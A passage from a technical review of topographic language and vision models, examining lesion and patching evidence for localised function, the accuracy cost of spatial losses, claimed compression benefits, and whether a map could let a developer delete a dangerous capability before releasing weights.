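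Most of AlKhamissi and colleagues' results fit the view that the projections produced nearly all of the topography. Topo-Omni differs from the baseline in layout, but hardly at all in selectivity, response profiles, brain predictivity or OmniBench scores. AlKhamissi and colleagues welcome this as evidence that the spatial loss rearranges responses without distorting them. That is a fair assessment for a neuroscientist who wants a capable model with a map. But it's a warning for anyone who hopes that topography will separate abilities from one another, because two models that compute the same thing also share units between abilities in the same way, however different their maps look.

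The interventions don't settle the question either. Adding a vector $\delta$ to the sheet is equivalent to adding $W_l^{+}\delta$ to the residual stream. If the projections are invertible, one could delete all 100 of them after training, leaving an ordinary transformer, then subtract the corresponding vectors from its residual stream and get the same collapse in face recognition.

Training only the projections on the same videos, with all of Qwen's weights frozen, could separate the two explanations with fairly little compute. If the clusters were as large as Topo-Omni's, the sheet would be a new set of axes for an unchanged model. If they were much weaker, the spatial loss must have changed the model's own computations. Measuring the effective dimensionality of the residual stream, as Deb and colleagues did for the hidden units of TopoNets, would also help, because an invertible projection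 can't affect a measurement taken outside the sheet.

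## Lesion and patching experiments with and without a spatial objective

Suppressing Topo-Omni's face-selective units almost eliminated its ability to recognise faces, but its developers did not try the same intervention on the model trained without a spatial loss. That comparison matters because ordinary language models also depend heavily on small groups of units, even though their units have no assigned spatial positions. Switching off such a group, just 1% of a model's units, often ruins its grammar.

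A spatial objective could make a function more local by reducing the number of units it depends on or by bringing those units closer together. Researchers can test for the first effect in any network, whether or not its units are arranged on a sheet, and most existing experiments test only for that effect.

### Language-selective units in ordinary models

*The LLM Language Network* (AlKhamissi, Tuckute and colleagues, 2025), which predates Topo-Omni, applied the human language localizer to ordinary models and lesioned ten of them, from GPT-2 Large to Llama-2-13B. The localizer used 240 sentences and 240 strings of non-words, each cut to at most 12 tokens, which removes most of the length difference that complicates TopoLM's localizer.

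Their units are the coordinates of the residual stream after each block. Llama-3.1-8B has 32 blocks with 4,096 coordinates each, so it has 131,072 units. Setting a unit to zero erases everything that earlier layers wrote to that coordinate, whereas in TopoLM it erases only one layer's contribution.

AlKhamissi and colleagues ranked the units by their t-values for sentences versus non-words and switched off the top 0.125, 0.25, 0.5 or 1 per cent. As a control, they switched off the same number of units drawn at random from the rest, three times per model. Each score below is the mean of three language benchmarks, two of which test grammar.

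| Model | Intact | Top 0.125% off | Top 1% off | Random 1% off |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 XL | 71.0 | 68.9 | 58.0 | 68.8 |
| Gemma-2B | 69.7 | 45.4 | 38.2 | 60.3 |
| Mistral-7B | 76.0 | 64.3 | 45.1 | 74.9 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 77.1 | 75.4 | 55.9 | 76.1 |
| Llama-2-13B | 75.8 | 69.3 | 36.9 | 72.9 |
| Average of all ten models | 73.3 | 61.0 | 44.8 | 70.9 |

The localizer finds units that matter far more than random ones. In Gemma-2B, switching off 46 units lowered the score by 24 points. On BLiMP, a grammar test where guessing scores 50, four of the ten models ended within 4 points of chance after losing their top 1 per cent of units. The effect varied widely between models. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct lost less than 2 points after losing its top 0.125 per cent, and GPT-2 XL still scored 75 on BLiMP without its top 1 per cent.

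These lesions were concentrated but not selective. People with damage confined to the language areas can often still do arithmetic and reason about other people's beliefs. By contrast, AlKhamissi and colleagues acknowledge that a model without its language units can't understand the input, so it fails every task posed in words. This makes such lesions a poor way to remove one capability while leaving others intact.

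The results were weaker for the units that the localizers linked to demanding arithmetic and to theory of mind. Switching off the top 1 per cent of these units had the expected specific effect in three of ten models for mathematical reasoning and in four of ten for theory of mind. Phi-3.5-Mini's score on a multiple-choice mathematics test fell from 40 to 32 after the targeted lesion, but was 42 after random lesions. Qwen2.5-3B's score fell from 49 to about 40 with either kind of lesion. On questions about false beliefs, its score fell from 82 to 77 when its theory-of-mind units were switched off, and to 47 when random units were switched off.

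Some of the mathematics failures are uninformative because models such as Falcon-7B, even when intact, scored no better than the 25% expected from guessing among four answers. The Qwen results are harder to dismiss. A localizer can evidently pick out units that respond to a kind of problem without finding the ones the model needs to solve it.

### Zeroing, averaging and activation patching

A lesion can also damage a model for reasons unrelated to what the unit represents. Suppose a unit's activation always lies between 4.9 and 5.1. The later layers were trained with values near 5, so setting the activation to zero gives them an input unlike any in training. Replacing the activation with its average of 5 would remove the unit's information with much less disturbance.

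Hanna, Belinkov and Pezzelle (2025), in *Are formal and functional linguistic mechanisms dissociated in language models?*, argue that unusually large activations could explain the effects of the language lesions. Some units in language models have activations up to 20 times larger than others in the same layer, and even storing those values imprecisely can badly harm a model. They suggest that the localizer found these units, and that zeroing them would have damaged the model whatever they represented.

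The objection is plausible but overstates how much the localizer favours units with large activations. The localizer ranks units by t-value, which doesn't depend on scale. If a unit's activations were 20 times larger, the difference between its responses to sentences and non-words would be 20 times larger, but so would the standard error. A few outliers could still be among the chosen units for other reasons, and random draws of units would usually miss them.

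The results for Gemma-2B give the objection some support. Random lesions of 0.5 per cent of units lowered its score by less than 1 point, while random lesions of 1 per cent lowered it by 9 points on average. At least one of the larger samples probably included unusually important units. It would help to test the objection with a control group whose activations are as large as those of the language units, and to repeat the lesions using average activations instead of zeros.

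Activation patching avoids artificial values altogether by replacing an activation with one the model computed for a different input. To find out which components carry the number of a noun, a researcher could proceed as follows:

1. Run the model on "The keys on the cabinet" and record how strongly it prefers "are" to "is".
2. Run it on "The key on the cabinet" and save the activations.
3. Run the first sentence again, but replace one component's activation with the saved one.
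4. Measure how far the preference moves towards "is".

If the preference hardly changes, that component alone carries little of the information that distinguishes the two sentences. The results depend on which sentences are paired, because the method can't detect anything the component does equally for both.

Hanna and colleagues used a fast approximation of this method to find circuits in five models with 2 to 8 billion parameters. They defined a circuit as a small set of connections between attention heads and MLPs that preserves at least 85 per cent of the model's performance on a task when every other connection carries values from the altered input. They studied five tasks that test linguistic form, such as verb agreement, and five that also need facts or reasoning, such as naming a country's capital.

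The circuits were small on average, ranging from 0.7 per cent of the model's connections for verb agreement to 3 per cent for a task about coloured objects. Circuits for different language-form tasks shared few connections. Hanna and colleagues measured overlap as the number of shared connections divided by the number in either circuit, and the median was 0.15. Two circuits of 100 connections each with that overlap would share about 26. The median overlap between a language-form task and another kind of task was 0.11, or about 20 shared connections for circuits of the same size.

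Running one task's circuit on another task showed more separation. Circuits for language form did better on other language-form tasks than on tasks that need facts or reasoning. The models may therefore reuse some mechanisms across grammar tasks, but there's no sign of a single compact language network. The analysis treats each MLP as one component, so it can't show which hidden units within an MLP matter.

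How units are chosen also makes a large difference. *When Is a Steerable Concept Representation Real?* (2026) multiplies each unit's activation by the gradient of the loss, which estimates how much the loss would change if that activation were zero. Lesions chosen this way for Chinese hurt Chinese significantly more than English in all 17 models tested, but lesions chosen for English were not reliably selective. The asymmetry reversed when units were ranked by another method. Estimating effects directly still seems a better way to find targets than using a localizer, which measures only responses.

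### Damaged weights and symptoms of aphasia

Benchmark scores measure how much a lesion impairs a model, but not what kind of language the damaged model produces. *Artificial Aphasias in Lesioned Language Models* (Roll, Kries and colleagues, 2026) therefore scored lesioned models for symptoms of aphasia, the loss of language abilities after brain damage. The study used five versions of Llama, Gemma and OLMo, each with about 1 billion parameters.

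Each lesion affected one of seven weight matrices in one layer: the query, key, value or output matrix of attention, or one of the three matrices of a gated MLP. Roll and colleagues set either a random 25, 50 or 75 per cent of the matrix's weights to zero, or all of them. They gave the lesioned model 20 prompts for tasks such as describing a scene or repeating a phrase. Another language model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, checked the answers for 21 symptoms, including missing function words, invented words and repetition loops. The study covers 2,528 lesions and 112,426 scored outputs.

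MLP lesions produced at least one symptom in 59.4 per cent of answers and attention lesions in 56.8 per cent. The kinds of symptoms differed more clearly than these rates. MLP lesions tended to produce vague, formulaic or off-topic text, while attention lesions disrupted fluency and word forms more. Replacing weights with their averages instead of zeros gave similar results, so the contrast doesn't depend on zeroing.

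The symptoms also varied with the depth of the lesion. Missing function words and shortened sentences were most common after lesions in the earliest layers, while false starts and sound-like errors peaked with lesions about 60 per cent of the way through the model. Lesions beyond about 70 per cent had almost no effect on the symptoms.

The resemblance to human aphasia was limited. Repetition loops appeared in 43.4 per cent of the models' outputs and 10.9 per cent of texts from a human aphasia archive. Difficulty finding words appeared in 0.3 per cent of the models' outputs and 22.2 per cent of the human texts. In a smaller set scored by speech-language experts, 33 pairs of symptoms tended to occur together in people, but only 3 did in models. Roll and colleagues conclude that human aphasia syndromes reflect how the brain is organised and are not an automatic result of damaging any language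 system.

These lesions show how well models tolerate local damage, but they can't test whether a language network exists because they did not target one. In a 7-billion-parameter model, lesions in a single layer produced no detectable symptoms. When Roll and colleagues damaged several layers at once, removing 25 per cent of the weights in one of the MLP matrices caused repetition loops in 41 per cent of answers. Removing a patch from one layer of a large topographic model might similarly have no visible effect, even if the patch covered a complete cluster.

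### Lesions in mixture-of-experts models

Mixture-of-experts language models already divide their MLPs into parts without arranging units on a sheet. Each MLP layer contains many smaller MLPs, called experts, and a small network called a router sends each token to a few of them. Each expert is therefore a ready-made group of weights to lesion.

Wang, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging Brains and Models*, tested OLMoE, which has 16 layers of 64 experts and uses 8 experts per layer for each token. They damaged experts by replacing their weights with random numbers of ordinary size. The router still sends tokens to a damaged expert, so the expert adds noise to the residual stream instead of contributing nothing.

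Wang and colleagues first damaged all 1,024 experts one at a time. Of these lesions, 1,020 lowered the score on a grammar test, mostly by tiny amounts, and 551 lowered the score on tests of sentence meaning. The same expert in the first layer had the largest effect on both, and four of the 15 most important experts for grammar were also among the 15 most important for meaning. They left these shared experts out when they later damaged groups of experts.

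| Test | Intact | After damage to the top 10% of relevant experts | Approximate number damaged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Meaning (correlation with human ratings) | 0.57 | 0.11 | 55 |
| Grammar (accuracy, chance is 50%) | 75.4% | 57.4% | 102 |

The percentages in this experiment are shares of the experts whose damage had lowered the relevant score, not of all the experts in the model. Damaging about 5 per cent of all experts was therefore enough to destroy most of the model's ability to judge meaning. Wang and colleagues do not report damaging the same number of randomly chosen experts, nor do they report how the meaning lesion affected grammar or how the grammar lesion affected meaning. The experiment shows that these experts are important together, but not that the two abilities are separable.

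For the 10 per cent grammar lesion and a 20 per cent meaning lesion, they then froze the damaged experts and retrained the others. Training on everyday dialogues recovered about 44 per cent of the lost grammar score and 25 per cent of the lost meaning score. Training on examples from the tests' own datasets raised both scores above their original levels, but this partly reflects practice at the test format, since an intact model would probably have improved too. The partial recovery from ordinary dialogue is more worrying for anyone who wants a lesion to be permanent, because it shows that the remaining experts took over some of the lost function.

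*Component-Level Lesioning of Language Models Reveals Clinically Aligned Aphasia Phenotypes* (Wang, Zheng and colleagues, 2026), a follow-up by the same group, added random controls and a dense model, OLMo, which has ordinary MLPs. The group fine-tuned OLMo and OLMoE on transcripts from people with Broca's aphasia (halting, ungrammatical speech) and Wernicke's aphasia (fluent speech that makes little sense), and identified the parts whose weights contributed most to learning each type. They then damaged up to 2 per cent of these parts in the original models, or about 20 experts in OLMoE.

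A text version of a clinical test that scores language from 0 to 100 measured the damage. The intact models scored between 93.97 and 94.82, barely above the test's cut-off of 93.8, so falling below the cut-off means little by itself, and the size of the decline is more informative. In both models, targeted lesions consistently lowered the score more than random lesions of the same size.

In the dense model, the lesions for the two types of aphasia ended up doing similar damage. In OLMoE, the Wernicke lesion did more damage than the Broca lesion, and the gap widened towards 2 per cent. Wang and colleagues take this as evidence that experts keep language functions more separate. A difference in total score can't establish that, because one lesion may simply have been more harmful overall. The damaged parts also differ in size, since an expert is a complete small MLP while the dense model's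 parts are hidden units. Still, this is one of the few lesion studies to test whether a constraint on a language model's structure makes its functions easier to separate.

### Patching a topographic vision transformer

The most direct test of a spatial objective comes from vision. In *Topographic Training Concentrates Causal Circuits Without Improving Neuron Monosemanticity*, Ranka, Pandere and D'souza (2026) trained a small vision transformer, ViT-S, to recognise 100 kinds of object. They trained three models from different random seeds at each of three penalty strengths (0, 0.1 and 1).

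They call their spatial penalty TopoLoss and credit it to Khosla and colleagues, but the TopoNets paper that introduced TopoLoss is by Deb, Deb and Ratan Murty. The formula is different too. Deb and colleagues compare a map of weights with a blurred copy, while Ranka and colleagues add up the squared differences between neighbours:

$$L_{\text{topo}}=\alpha\sum_{(i,j)\ \text{adjacent}}\lVert w_i-w_j\rVert^2$$

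Here $w_i$ holds the weights of unit $i$, and $\alpha$ is the penalty strength. Halving every weight cuts this penalty to a quarter, so training can reduce the spatial loss partly by shrinking the weights, unlike in a TopoNet. This penalty more closely resembles the weight loss that Truong and Hasson tested. The penalty applies to the output matrix of every attention layer, whose 384 units lie on a 16 by 24 sheet.

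Ranka and colleagues used activation patching to test whether the penalty made the model rely more heavily on particular units. For each of 20 categories in each model, they found the 16 units in a middle layer that were most active for pictures of that category. For goldfish, for example, they copied those units' activations from a goldfish picture into the model while it processed a picture of something else. They then divided the absolute change in the category's score by the absolute change from patching 16 random units.

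They also tested whether single units became more monosemantic, meaning that they responded to fewer categories. If $p_c$ is the share of a unit's activation that falls on category $c$, their measure is

$$M=1-\frac{H}{H_{\max}},\qquad H=-\sum_c p_c\ln p_c$$

where $H_{\max}$ is the value of $H$ for a unit that responds equally to all 100 categories. Such a unit scores 0, and a unit that responds to only one category scores 1. A unit that responds equally to ten categories and ignores the other 90 scores 0.5.

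| Penalty strength | Patching ratio | Average distance between the 16 units | Monosemanticity | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.68 | 10.60 | 0.234 | 61.2% |
| 0.1 | 2.27 | 10.53 | 0.235 | 61.4% |
| 1 | 2.79 | 9.95 | 0.236 | 59.6% |

The patching ratio rose by about two thirds from the baseline to the strongest penalty, but monosemanticity did not change significantly. A score of 0.234 corresponds to a unit that responds equally to about 34 categories, so the typical unit still responded to many. Ranka and colleagues conclude that the penalty organises groups of units without making individual units more specialised.

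The increase in the ratio looks real but is less certain than the reported p-value of below 0.0001 suggests. That test treats 60 combinations of category and model as independent, but only three models were trained separately at each penalty strength. Comparing the averages of those models gives p = 0.082. All three models with the strongest penalty had ratios of at least 2.5, which supports the increase, but the ratio in a smaller, four-layer transformer never exceeded 1.42.

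It's also unclear whether the ratio reflects a special circuit or just larger changes in activation. Ranka and colleagues chose the units for their strong activation, so patching will usually change their values more than those of random units. If the chosen units change three times as much, and the same change has the same effect in any unit, the ratio can be about 3 without any special circuit. This may explain why the ordinary model already scored 1.68. The penalty could have raised the ratio by making activation sizes more unequal.

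The paper overstates its findings when it describes the chosen units as clusters that are causally sufficient for the prediction. Sufficiency would require the patch to make the model predict the category, and a change in its score does not show that. The units may not form clusters either, because the selection did not require them to touch. Sixteen random units on this sheet are 10.62 steps apart on average, compared with 2.14 for a compact 4 by 4 block. At the strongest penalty, the chosen units were 9.95 steps apart on average, about 8 per cent of the way from random placement to a compact block.

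The weaker penalty accounts for more than half of the rise in the patching ratio, yet the units under it were not significantly closer together than in the baseline (p = 0.66). A shorter distance between units apparently did not cause that part of the rise.

Ranka and colleagues also used sparse autoencoders, which re-express a layer's activity as a combination of many learned features. They found that the average number of active features fell by 11 per cent at the strongest penalty, but warned that accuracy explains much of the variation in this number across models. The reported averages also exceed 1,100 active features per token, although the autoencoder they describe allows only 32, so either the description or the count must be wrong. This result is weak evidence that the penalty separates functions.

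### Contiguous patches

None of the papers on Topoformer, TopoLM, TopoNets and Topo-Omni reports removing a contiguous patch of units from a language model and testing which abilities remain. Ranka and colleagues list repeating their experiment in language models as future work, but that would not test contiguity if they again chose units by activation. The closest existing experiment is the circular lesion that Blauch and colleagues made in the ITN, a vision network. The lesioned network also lost some of its other abilities.

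Lesions in ordinary models can't fill this gap, but they set the standard a topographic model has to beat. If lesioning a patch of TopoLM impaired its handling of verbs more than nouns, one could credit the spatial loss only after checking that lesioning the same number of individually chosen units in the baseline produces a less selective deficit.

The existing results also don't show how much of a function a patch would capture. The 1 per cent lesions by AlKhamissi and colleagues could take units from any layer. In TopoLM, 1 per cent of all units is 188, so a lesion of that size could cover roughly a quarter of one sheet or about 8 positions on each of the 24 sheets.

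## What the spatial losses cost, and the efficiency claimed for them

Nobody has yet shown that a spatial loss makes an ability easier to remove from a language model, but several groups have measured how their spatial constraints affect accuracy. They mostly describe the drop in accuracy as small. This is fair for Topo-Omni, which started from an already trained model. But TopoLM, which was trained from scratch, predicts text clearly worse than its baseline and would need roughly twice as much computation to close the gap.

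### Scores against matched controls

The most informative control is the same model trained on the same data without the spatial constraint.

| Model | Test | Control | Control's score | Topographic score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One-layer Topoformer, spatial querying only | Film-review accuracy | Ordinary one-layer model | 0.83 | 0.81 |
| One-layer Topoformer, both mechanisms | Film-review accuracy | Ordinary one-layer model | 0.83 | 0.75 |
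| Topoformer-BERT | GLUE | BERT with one head | 76.9 | 75.3 |
| Topoformer-BERT | GLUE | BERT with several heads | 78.1 | 75.3 |
| TopoLM | Validation loss (lower is better) | Same model, spatial weight 0 | 2.966 | 3.075 |
| TopoLM | BLiMP | Same model, spatial weight 0 | 0.76 | 0.71 |
| TopoLM | GLUE | Same model, spatial weight 0 | 0.65 | 0.68 |
| GPT-Neo TopoNets | BLiMP | Same model, τ = 0 | Only plotted | Comparable |
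| NanoGPT TopoNets | BLiMP | Same model, τ = 0 | Only plotted | Close, slightly lower as τ rises |
| Topo-Omni | OmniBench | Same model, fine-tuned without spatial loss | 43.70 | 43.78 |

Topoformer-BERT needs two controls, a multi-head BERT and a single-head BERT, because its design allows only one attention head. Going from several heads to one lowered the GLUE score by 1.2 points, and adding the local connections lowered it by another 1.6. A Topoformer therefore scores 2.8 points below an ordinary multi-head BERT.

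Nearly half of the 1.6-point drop comes from one GLUE test, STS-B, which measures how well a model rates the similarity in meaning of two sentences. The score fell 7 points, from 82.1 to 75.1. The next largest drop, 3.3 points, was on MRPC, which tests whether a model can recognize paraphrases. Both tests have only a few thousand training examples. On QQP, a similar task to MRPC with hundreds of thousands of pairs, the score fell only 0.7 points. Topoformer may need more examples to learn to compare sentences, but Binhuraib and colleagues report one score per model, so some of this pattern could be noise.

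The one-layer models lost more accuracy. With both mechanisms, the error rate on film reviews rose from 17 to 25 per cent. That was 6 points higher than with query pooling alone, but the version with both mechanisms also used narrower pools and larger batches, which it needed because its training was less stable. Binhuraib and colleagues found that narrower query pools improved accuracy, so the local connections after the values may have reduced accuracy by more than 6 points.

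For TopoNets, Deb and colleagues plot the BLiMP scores but don't give the numbers. They also plot the GPT-Neo models' perplexity on web text, with values between 4.6 and 5.0. A perplexity that low would be extraordinary for a small model trained only on Wikipedia, so the axis probably shows the loss, which is the logarithm of perplexity. If so, small gaps on the plot mean substantial differences in perplexity.

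Deb and colleagues' fine-tuning results don't show an advantage either. When they fine-tuned NanoGPT models on Python code, the baseline's loss fell by about 0.61 and the TopoNets' losses fell by 0.64 to 0.73. They present this as a larger improvement, but a model that starts with a higher loss has more room to improve and may still end with a higher loss.

The clearest figures for TopoNets come from image classification on ImageNet. With TopoLoss in the same eight places as the TDANN's spatial loss, accuracy fell by 3 per cent from the baseline, compared with 6 per cent for the TDANN. The two networks were trained on different tasks, so only these changes are comparable. When Deb and colleagues applied TopoLoss to all 19 convolutional layers in the network's residual blocks, accuracy fell by 7 per cent. In their worst ResNet-18, with τ at 50, it fell by 25 per cent. LLCNN-G, an earlier vision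 network with lateral connections between nearby units, lost 41 per cent. TopoLoss therefore seems to reduce accuracy less than earlier methods in vision, but strong smoothing still reduces it considerably.

### What TopoLM's gap is worth

Validation loss is the average of −ln *p*, where *p* is the probability the model gave to the token that actually came next. Raising *e* to the power of the loss gives the perplexity, roughly the number of equally likely tokens the model is choosing among:

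$$e^{3.075}\approx 21.7,\qquad e^{2.966}\approx 19.4,\qquad e^{0.109}\approx 1.115$$

TopoLM's perplexity is therefore 11.5 per cent higher than its baseline's.

A scaling law, which predicts a model's loss from its size and training data, can convert this gap into computation. Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, fitted one to more than 400 models:

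$$L(N,D)=1.69+\frac{406.4}{N^{0.34}}+\frac{410.7}{D^{0.28}}$$

Here $N$ is the number of parameters and $D$ is the number of training tokens. For 129 million parameters and 10 billion tokens, the terms are 1.69, 0.71 and 0.65, which add up to 3.05. This sum lies between the two losses that Rathi and colleagues measured, so the formula is at least in the right range.

To lower the loss by 0.109 with more text alone, the formula's last term has to fall from 0.65 to 0.54, which takes 1.9 times as many tokens. Enlarging the model and the text together takes less computation. About 31 per cent more of each is enough, and since computation grows with the product of the two, the total is 1.7 times the original. In *Chinchilla Scaling*, Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024) refitted the formula and got 2.1 times for text alone and 1.7 times for both.

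These estimates could be well off. The formula comes from different text and assumes the model sees each token only once. Rathi and colleagues don't report how many tokens either model had processed when early stopping ended its training, so part of the gap may reflect different stopping points. More training might also fail to close the gap if the spatial loss limits what the layers can represent. Although the runs weren't repeated, the gap itself is very probably real, because the validation loss of models this size usually varies by much less than 0.1 between random seeds.

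Rathi and colleagues conclude that TopoLM's resemblance to the brain comes at "virtually no cost" to performance or brain alignment. This is reasonable for brain alignment, since the average Brain-Score hardly changed, but it understates the loss in performance. TopoLM scored lower than the baseline on every part of BLiMP. The fall from 0.76 to 0.71 removes about a fifth of the baseline's margin over chance, since guessing would score 0.50.

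TopoLM's 3-point gain on GLUE is weak evidence in its favour, because it appears to come from one run of each model, and scores on the smaller GLUE tests can vary by several points between runs. Rathi and colleagues suggest that the spatial loss reduced overfitting during fine-tuning. This is plausible, since some GLUE tests have little training data. Fine-tuning TopoLM without the spatial loss would test the explanation.

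### Cost at larger scale

Every topographic language model trained from scratch so far is tiny by current standards. Nobody knows how the performance penalty changes with size, which could determine whether a spatial loss is practical for a large model. If a model with 70 billion parameters, trained on 1.4 trillion tokens, had the same 0.109 gap in loss, closing it would take about 50 times as much computation by the original formula and several hundred times as much by the refitted one, because so little of the loss at that scale can still be reduced. If the gap instead shrank in proportion to the reducible part of the loss, the multiplier would stay near 1.7.

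The only relevant evidence comes from Deb and colleagues, who trained NanoGPT TopoNets on 1 billion to 10 billion tokens. The gap on BLiMP didn't seem to grow with more text. This is mildly encouraging, but BLiMP is a coarse measure and the models were all the same size. Deb and colleagues suggest studying scaling laws for topographic networks, which would require measuring validation loss at several model sizes with and without the spatial loss.

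Calculating a spatial loss adds little to the computation required for training. Deb and colleagues report an overhead of 1 to 2 per cent in preliminary tests. Rathi and colleagues don't give separate training times for TopoLM and its baseline. If every token counts as one observation, calculating the correlations within TopoLM's five neighbourhoods should add roughly 1.4 per cent to the arithmetic of each training step. Comparing all pairs of units in every layer would add about 11 per cent. Actual running times may differ because moving activations through memory also takes time.

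Topo-Omni's projections add more computation, increasing the matrix arithmetic in its language module by roughly a tenth. A developer could delete them after training to avoid this extra arithmetic, but would then have to calculate the sheet separately whenever someone wanted to see it.

### Why Topo-Omni's cost is close to zero

Topo-Omni's scores on OmniBench correspond to 500 correct answers out of 1,142, against 499 for the version fine-tuned without the spatial loss and 495 for the original Qwen model. The two fine-tuned models got nearly the same questions right. AlKhamissi and colleagues used a significance test that depends only on the questions one model got right and the other got wrong. Their p-values imply 24 such questions out of 771 about speech, and 4 out of 265 about sound events. With so few disagreements, a drop in accuracy of more than about one percentage point would probably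 have been visible.

But this isn't comparable with the spatial loss's effect on TopoLM's performance. TopoLM had to learn language while satisfying the spatial loss, whereas Topo-Omni started with abilities that Qwen had already learned. Fine-tuning on the original model's own captions helped to preserve those abilities, and changes to the projections could account for much of the reduction in the spatial loss, so very similar scores are to be expected.

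AlKhamissi and colleagues overstate their result when they conclude that spatial organization need not reduce performance. They added a map to a trained model without a measurable drop in its score on one benchmark of pictures, sound and text. They don't report the model's loss on ordinary text or its scores in mathematics or programming, and the video captions would do little to preserve its performance in those areas. They acknowledge that the method ties the model to its original behaviour, and leave training from scratch to future work.

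Adding the map afterwards clearly has smaller drawbacks for someone who only wants a readable map, but anyone who wants the spatial loss to change which units an ability depends on may still have to accept drawbacks closer to TopoLM's.

### Pruning small weights

Deb and colleagues also argue that topography makes models more efficient, which could offset the drawbacks of the spatial loss. They tested this in two ways. The first was pruning, which sets the weights with the smallest absolute values to zero. When they pruned up to 80 per cent of the weights, performance fell less in TopoNets than in the baselines, both in image classifiers and in GPT-Neo.

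To produce this result, TopoLoss must have changed the weights themselves, not just their arrangement, because pruning ignores where a weight lies on the sheet.

Deb and colleagues interpret the resistance to pruning as a sign that TopoNets have sparser weights, with more of them close to zero. The loss doesn't reward this directly, because it ignores the overall size of the weights. Redundancy is another possible explanation, because units with similar incoming weights can partly replace one another. Comparing the distributions of weight sizes in the two kinds of model would help distinguish these explanations.

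The practical benefit is also hard to judge because the reported results emphasise how far performance falls with pruning rather than how well the pruned model works. If pruning lowered a baseline's accuracy from 70 to 50 per cent and a TopoNet's from 55 to 45, the TopoNet would lose half as much accuracy, but the pruned baseline would still be the better model to use.

Scattered zeros don't usually make a model faster, because graphics processors multiply matrices in dense blocks and ordinary software multiplies the zeros too. Nvidia's A100, the processor used for TopoLM, has circuits that can double the peak speed of matrix multiplication, but only when at least two of every four neighbouring weights are zero. Pruning weights by size alone doesn't produce that pattern, although specialised software can gain some speed without it at high sparsity.

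Pruning can save storage. If 80 per cent of the weights are removed, a file could store each remaining weight in 16 bits and use one extra bit per position to mark whether the weight was kept. The file would then need 0.2 × 16 + 1 = 4.2 bits per original weight, about a quarter of the full size. Deb and colleagues report neither file sizes nor running times.

### Shrinking the sheet

Their second test, downsampling, uses the sheet directly. For the largest reduction in a GPT-Neo model, it works roughly like this:

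1. Arrange the incoming weights of an MLP's 3,072 hidden units on their 48 by 64 sheet.
2. Shrink the sheet to about 21 by 28, which leaves 588 sets of weights.
3. Multiply the layer's input by this smaller matrix to get 588 activations.
4. Enlarge the result to 3,072 activations, add each unit's own bias and continue as usual.

This removes about 80 per cent of the first matrix in every MLP. Those matrices hold only 28 million of the model's weights, so the total falls by 19 per cent, from 125.6 million to 102.3 million. Deb and colleagues report that TopoNets maintained their performance, especially at high values of τ. Among the NanoGPT models, the one with τ at 50 performed far better after downsampling than the baseline and the TopoNets with lower τ.

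This advantage is largely built into the training, because the downsampling test is a milder version of the blur in TopoLoss. The blur shrinks each side of the sheet by a factor of 3, while the test shrinks it by only about 2.2. A model trained with a strong TopoLoss should therefore pass the test almost by definition.

The baseline, meanwhile, is at a disadvantage that has little to do with how compressible it is. Take the six weights from the earlier example of TopoLoss, and keep only the average of each group of three:

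| Order | Weights | Averages kept | Share of squared weight lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sorted | 3, 2, 1, −1, −2, −3 | 2, −2 | 14% |
| Mixed | 3, −2, 1, −3, 2, −1 | 0.67, −0.67 | 90% |

Both rows can come from the same network with its units in a different order. Downsampling a baseline averages the weights of unrelated units, as in the mixed row. A fairer control, which Deb and colleagues don't report, would first reorder the baseline's hidden units so that similar ones were neighbours. The TopoNet would probably still do better, because training has made 768 maps smooth under one shared order, but its advantage should shrink.

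Doing better than a badly damaged baseline is also a low standard. Their plot of validation loss after downsampling NanoGPT has a scale that extends to 14, so at least one downsampled model seems to have done worse than guessing uniformly among GPT-2's 50,257 tokens, which would give a loss of 10.8.

A more useful comparison would be with an ordinary model that had 102 million parameters from the start. The formula of Hoffmann and colleagues implies that reducing a model from 125.6 million to 102.3 million parameters raises the language-modelling loss by only about 0.05, or 5 per cent in perplexity. To be worthwhile as compression, TopoLoss and downsampling together would have to raise it by less than that. TopoLM's different spatial loss raised it by about twice as much before any compression. The TopoNets that compress best have the highest τ, and these tend to lose the most performance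 before they are compressed.

One advantage of downsampling over pruning scattered weights is that it leaves a smaller dense matrix, which ordinary hardware can multiply faster. The gain is limited because attention and the second MLP matrix keep their full size. In a GPT-2-style block, the first MLP matrix holds a third of the weights, so removing 80 per cent of it saves at most about 27 per cent of the block's matrix arithmetic. Enlarging the activations also takes time, which offsets some of the gain.

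### Compared with ordinary compression

Established methods compress much larger models without special training. In *SparseGPT* (2023), Frantar and Alistarh removed at least half the weights of models with up to 175 billion parameters, with little loss of accuracy and no retraining. Their method adjusts the remaining weights to compensate. Simply removing the smallest weights, as Deb and colleagues did, worked much worse on the largest models.

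Quantisation, which stores each weight with fewer bits, is more widely used. In *GPTQ*, Frantar, Ashkboos and colleagues (2022) reduced models of the same size to 3 or 4 bits per weight with little loss of accuracy. In August 2025, OpenAI released its open-weight gpt-oss models with most weights already stored in about 4 bits. At 16 bits per weight, the full GPT-Neo model takes up about 251 megabytes and the downsampled one about 205. Storing every weight of the full model in 4 bits would take about 63 megabytes, though a model this small may lose more accuracy than a large one.

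Topography could still have a role alongside these methods, since an engineer could also quantise a downsampled TopoNet. But Deb and colleagues compare TopoNets only with baselines that receive the same pruning or downsampling, not with baselines compressed by the best available method. While their results show that TopoLoss makes weights easier to prune or downsample, they don't yet show that training with it is a good way to get a smaller or faster language model.

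## Whether a patch could be cut out to remove a capability

A spatial loss reduces accuracy and has not yet proved to be a good way to compress a model. It could still be worth using if it made dangerous capabilities removable. Suppose a company wants to release the weights of a model that has learned some virology. If everything the model needs for virology lay in one region of a sheet, the company could delete that region and release the rest.

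### Why a compact target would help

An engineer can search for a patch much more thoroughly than for a scattered set of units. A 6 by 6 patch covers just under 5 per cent of one of TopoLM's 28 by 28 sheets and fits in 529 positions on each sheet, or 12,696 across all 24. The engineer could delete each patch in turn and measure how much worse the model becomes at virology and at everything else. At five seconds a test, this would take about 18 hours. But there are about 10⁶² ways to choose 36 units from a single sheet, so without a map the engineer has to shortlist units by an indirect measure, usually selectivity. Lesions in ordinary models suggest that selective units are not always the ones a model needs.

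A map also shows which units lie next to the patch. If those units respond to medical text, a reviewer knows to check the model's medical abilities after deleting the patch.

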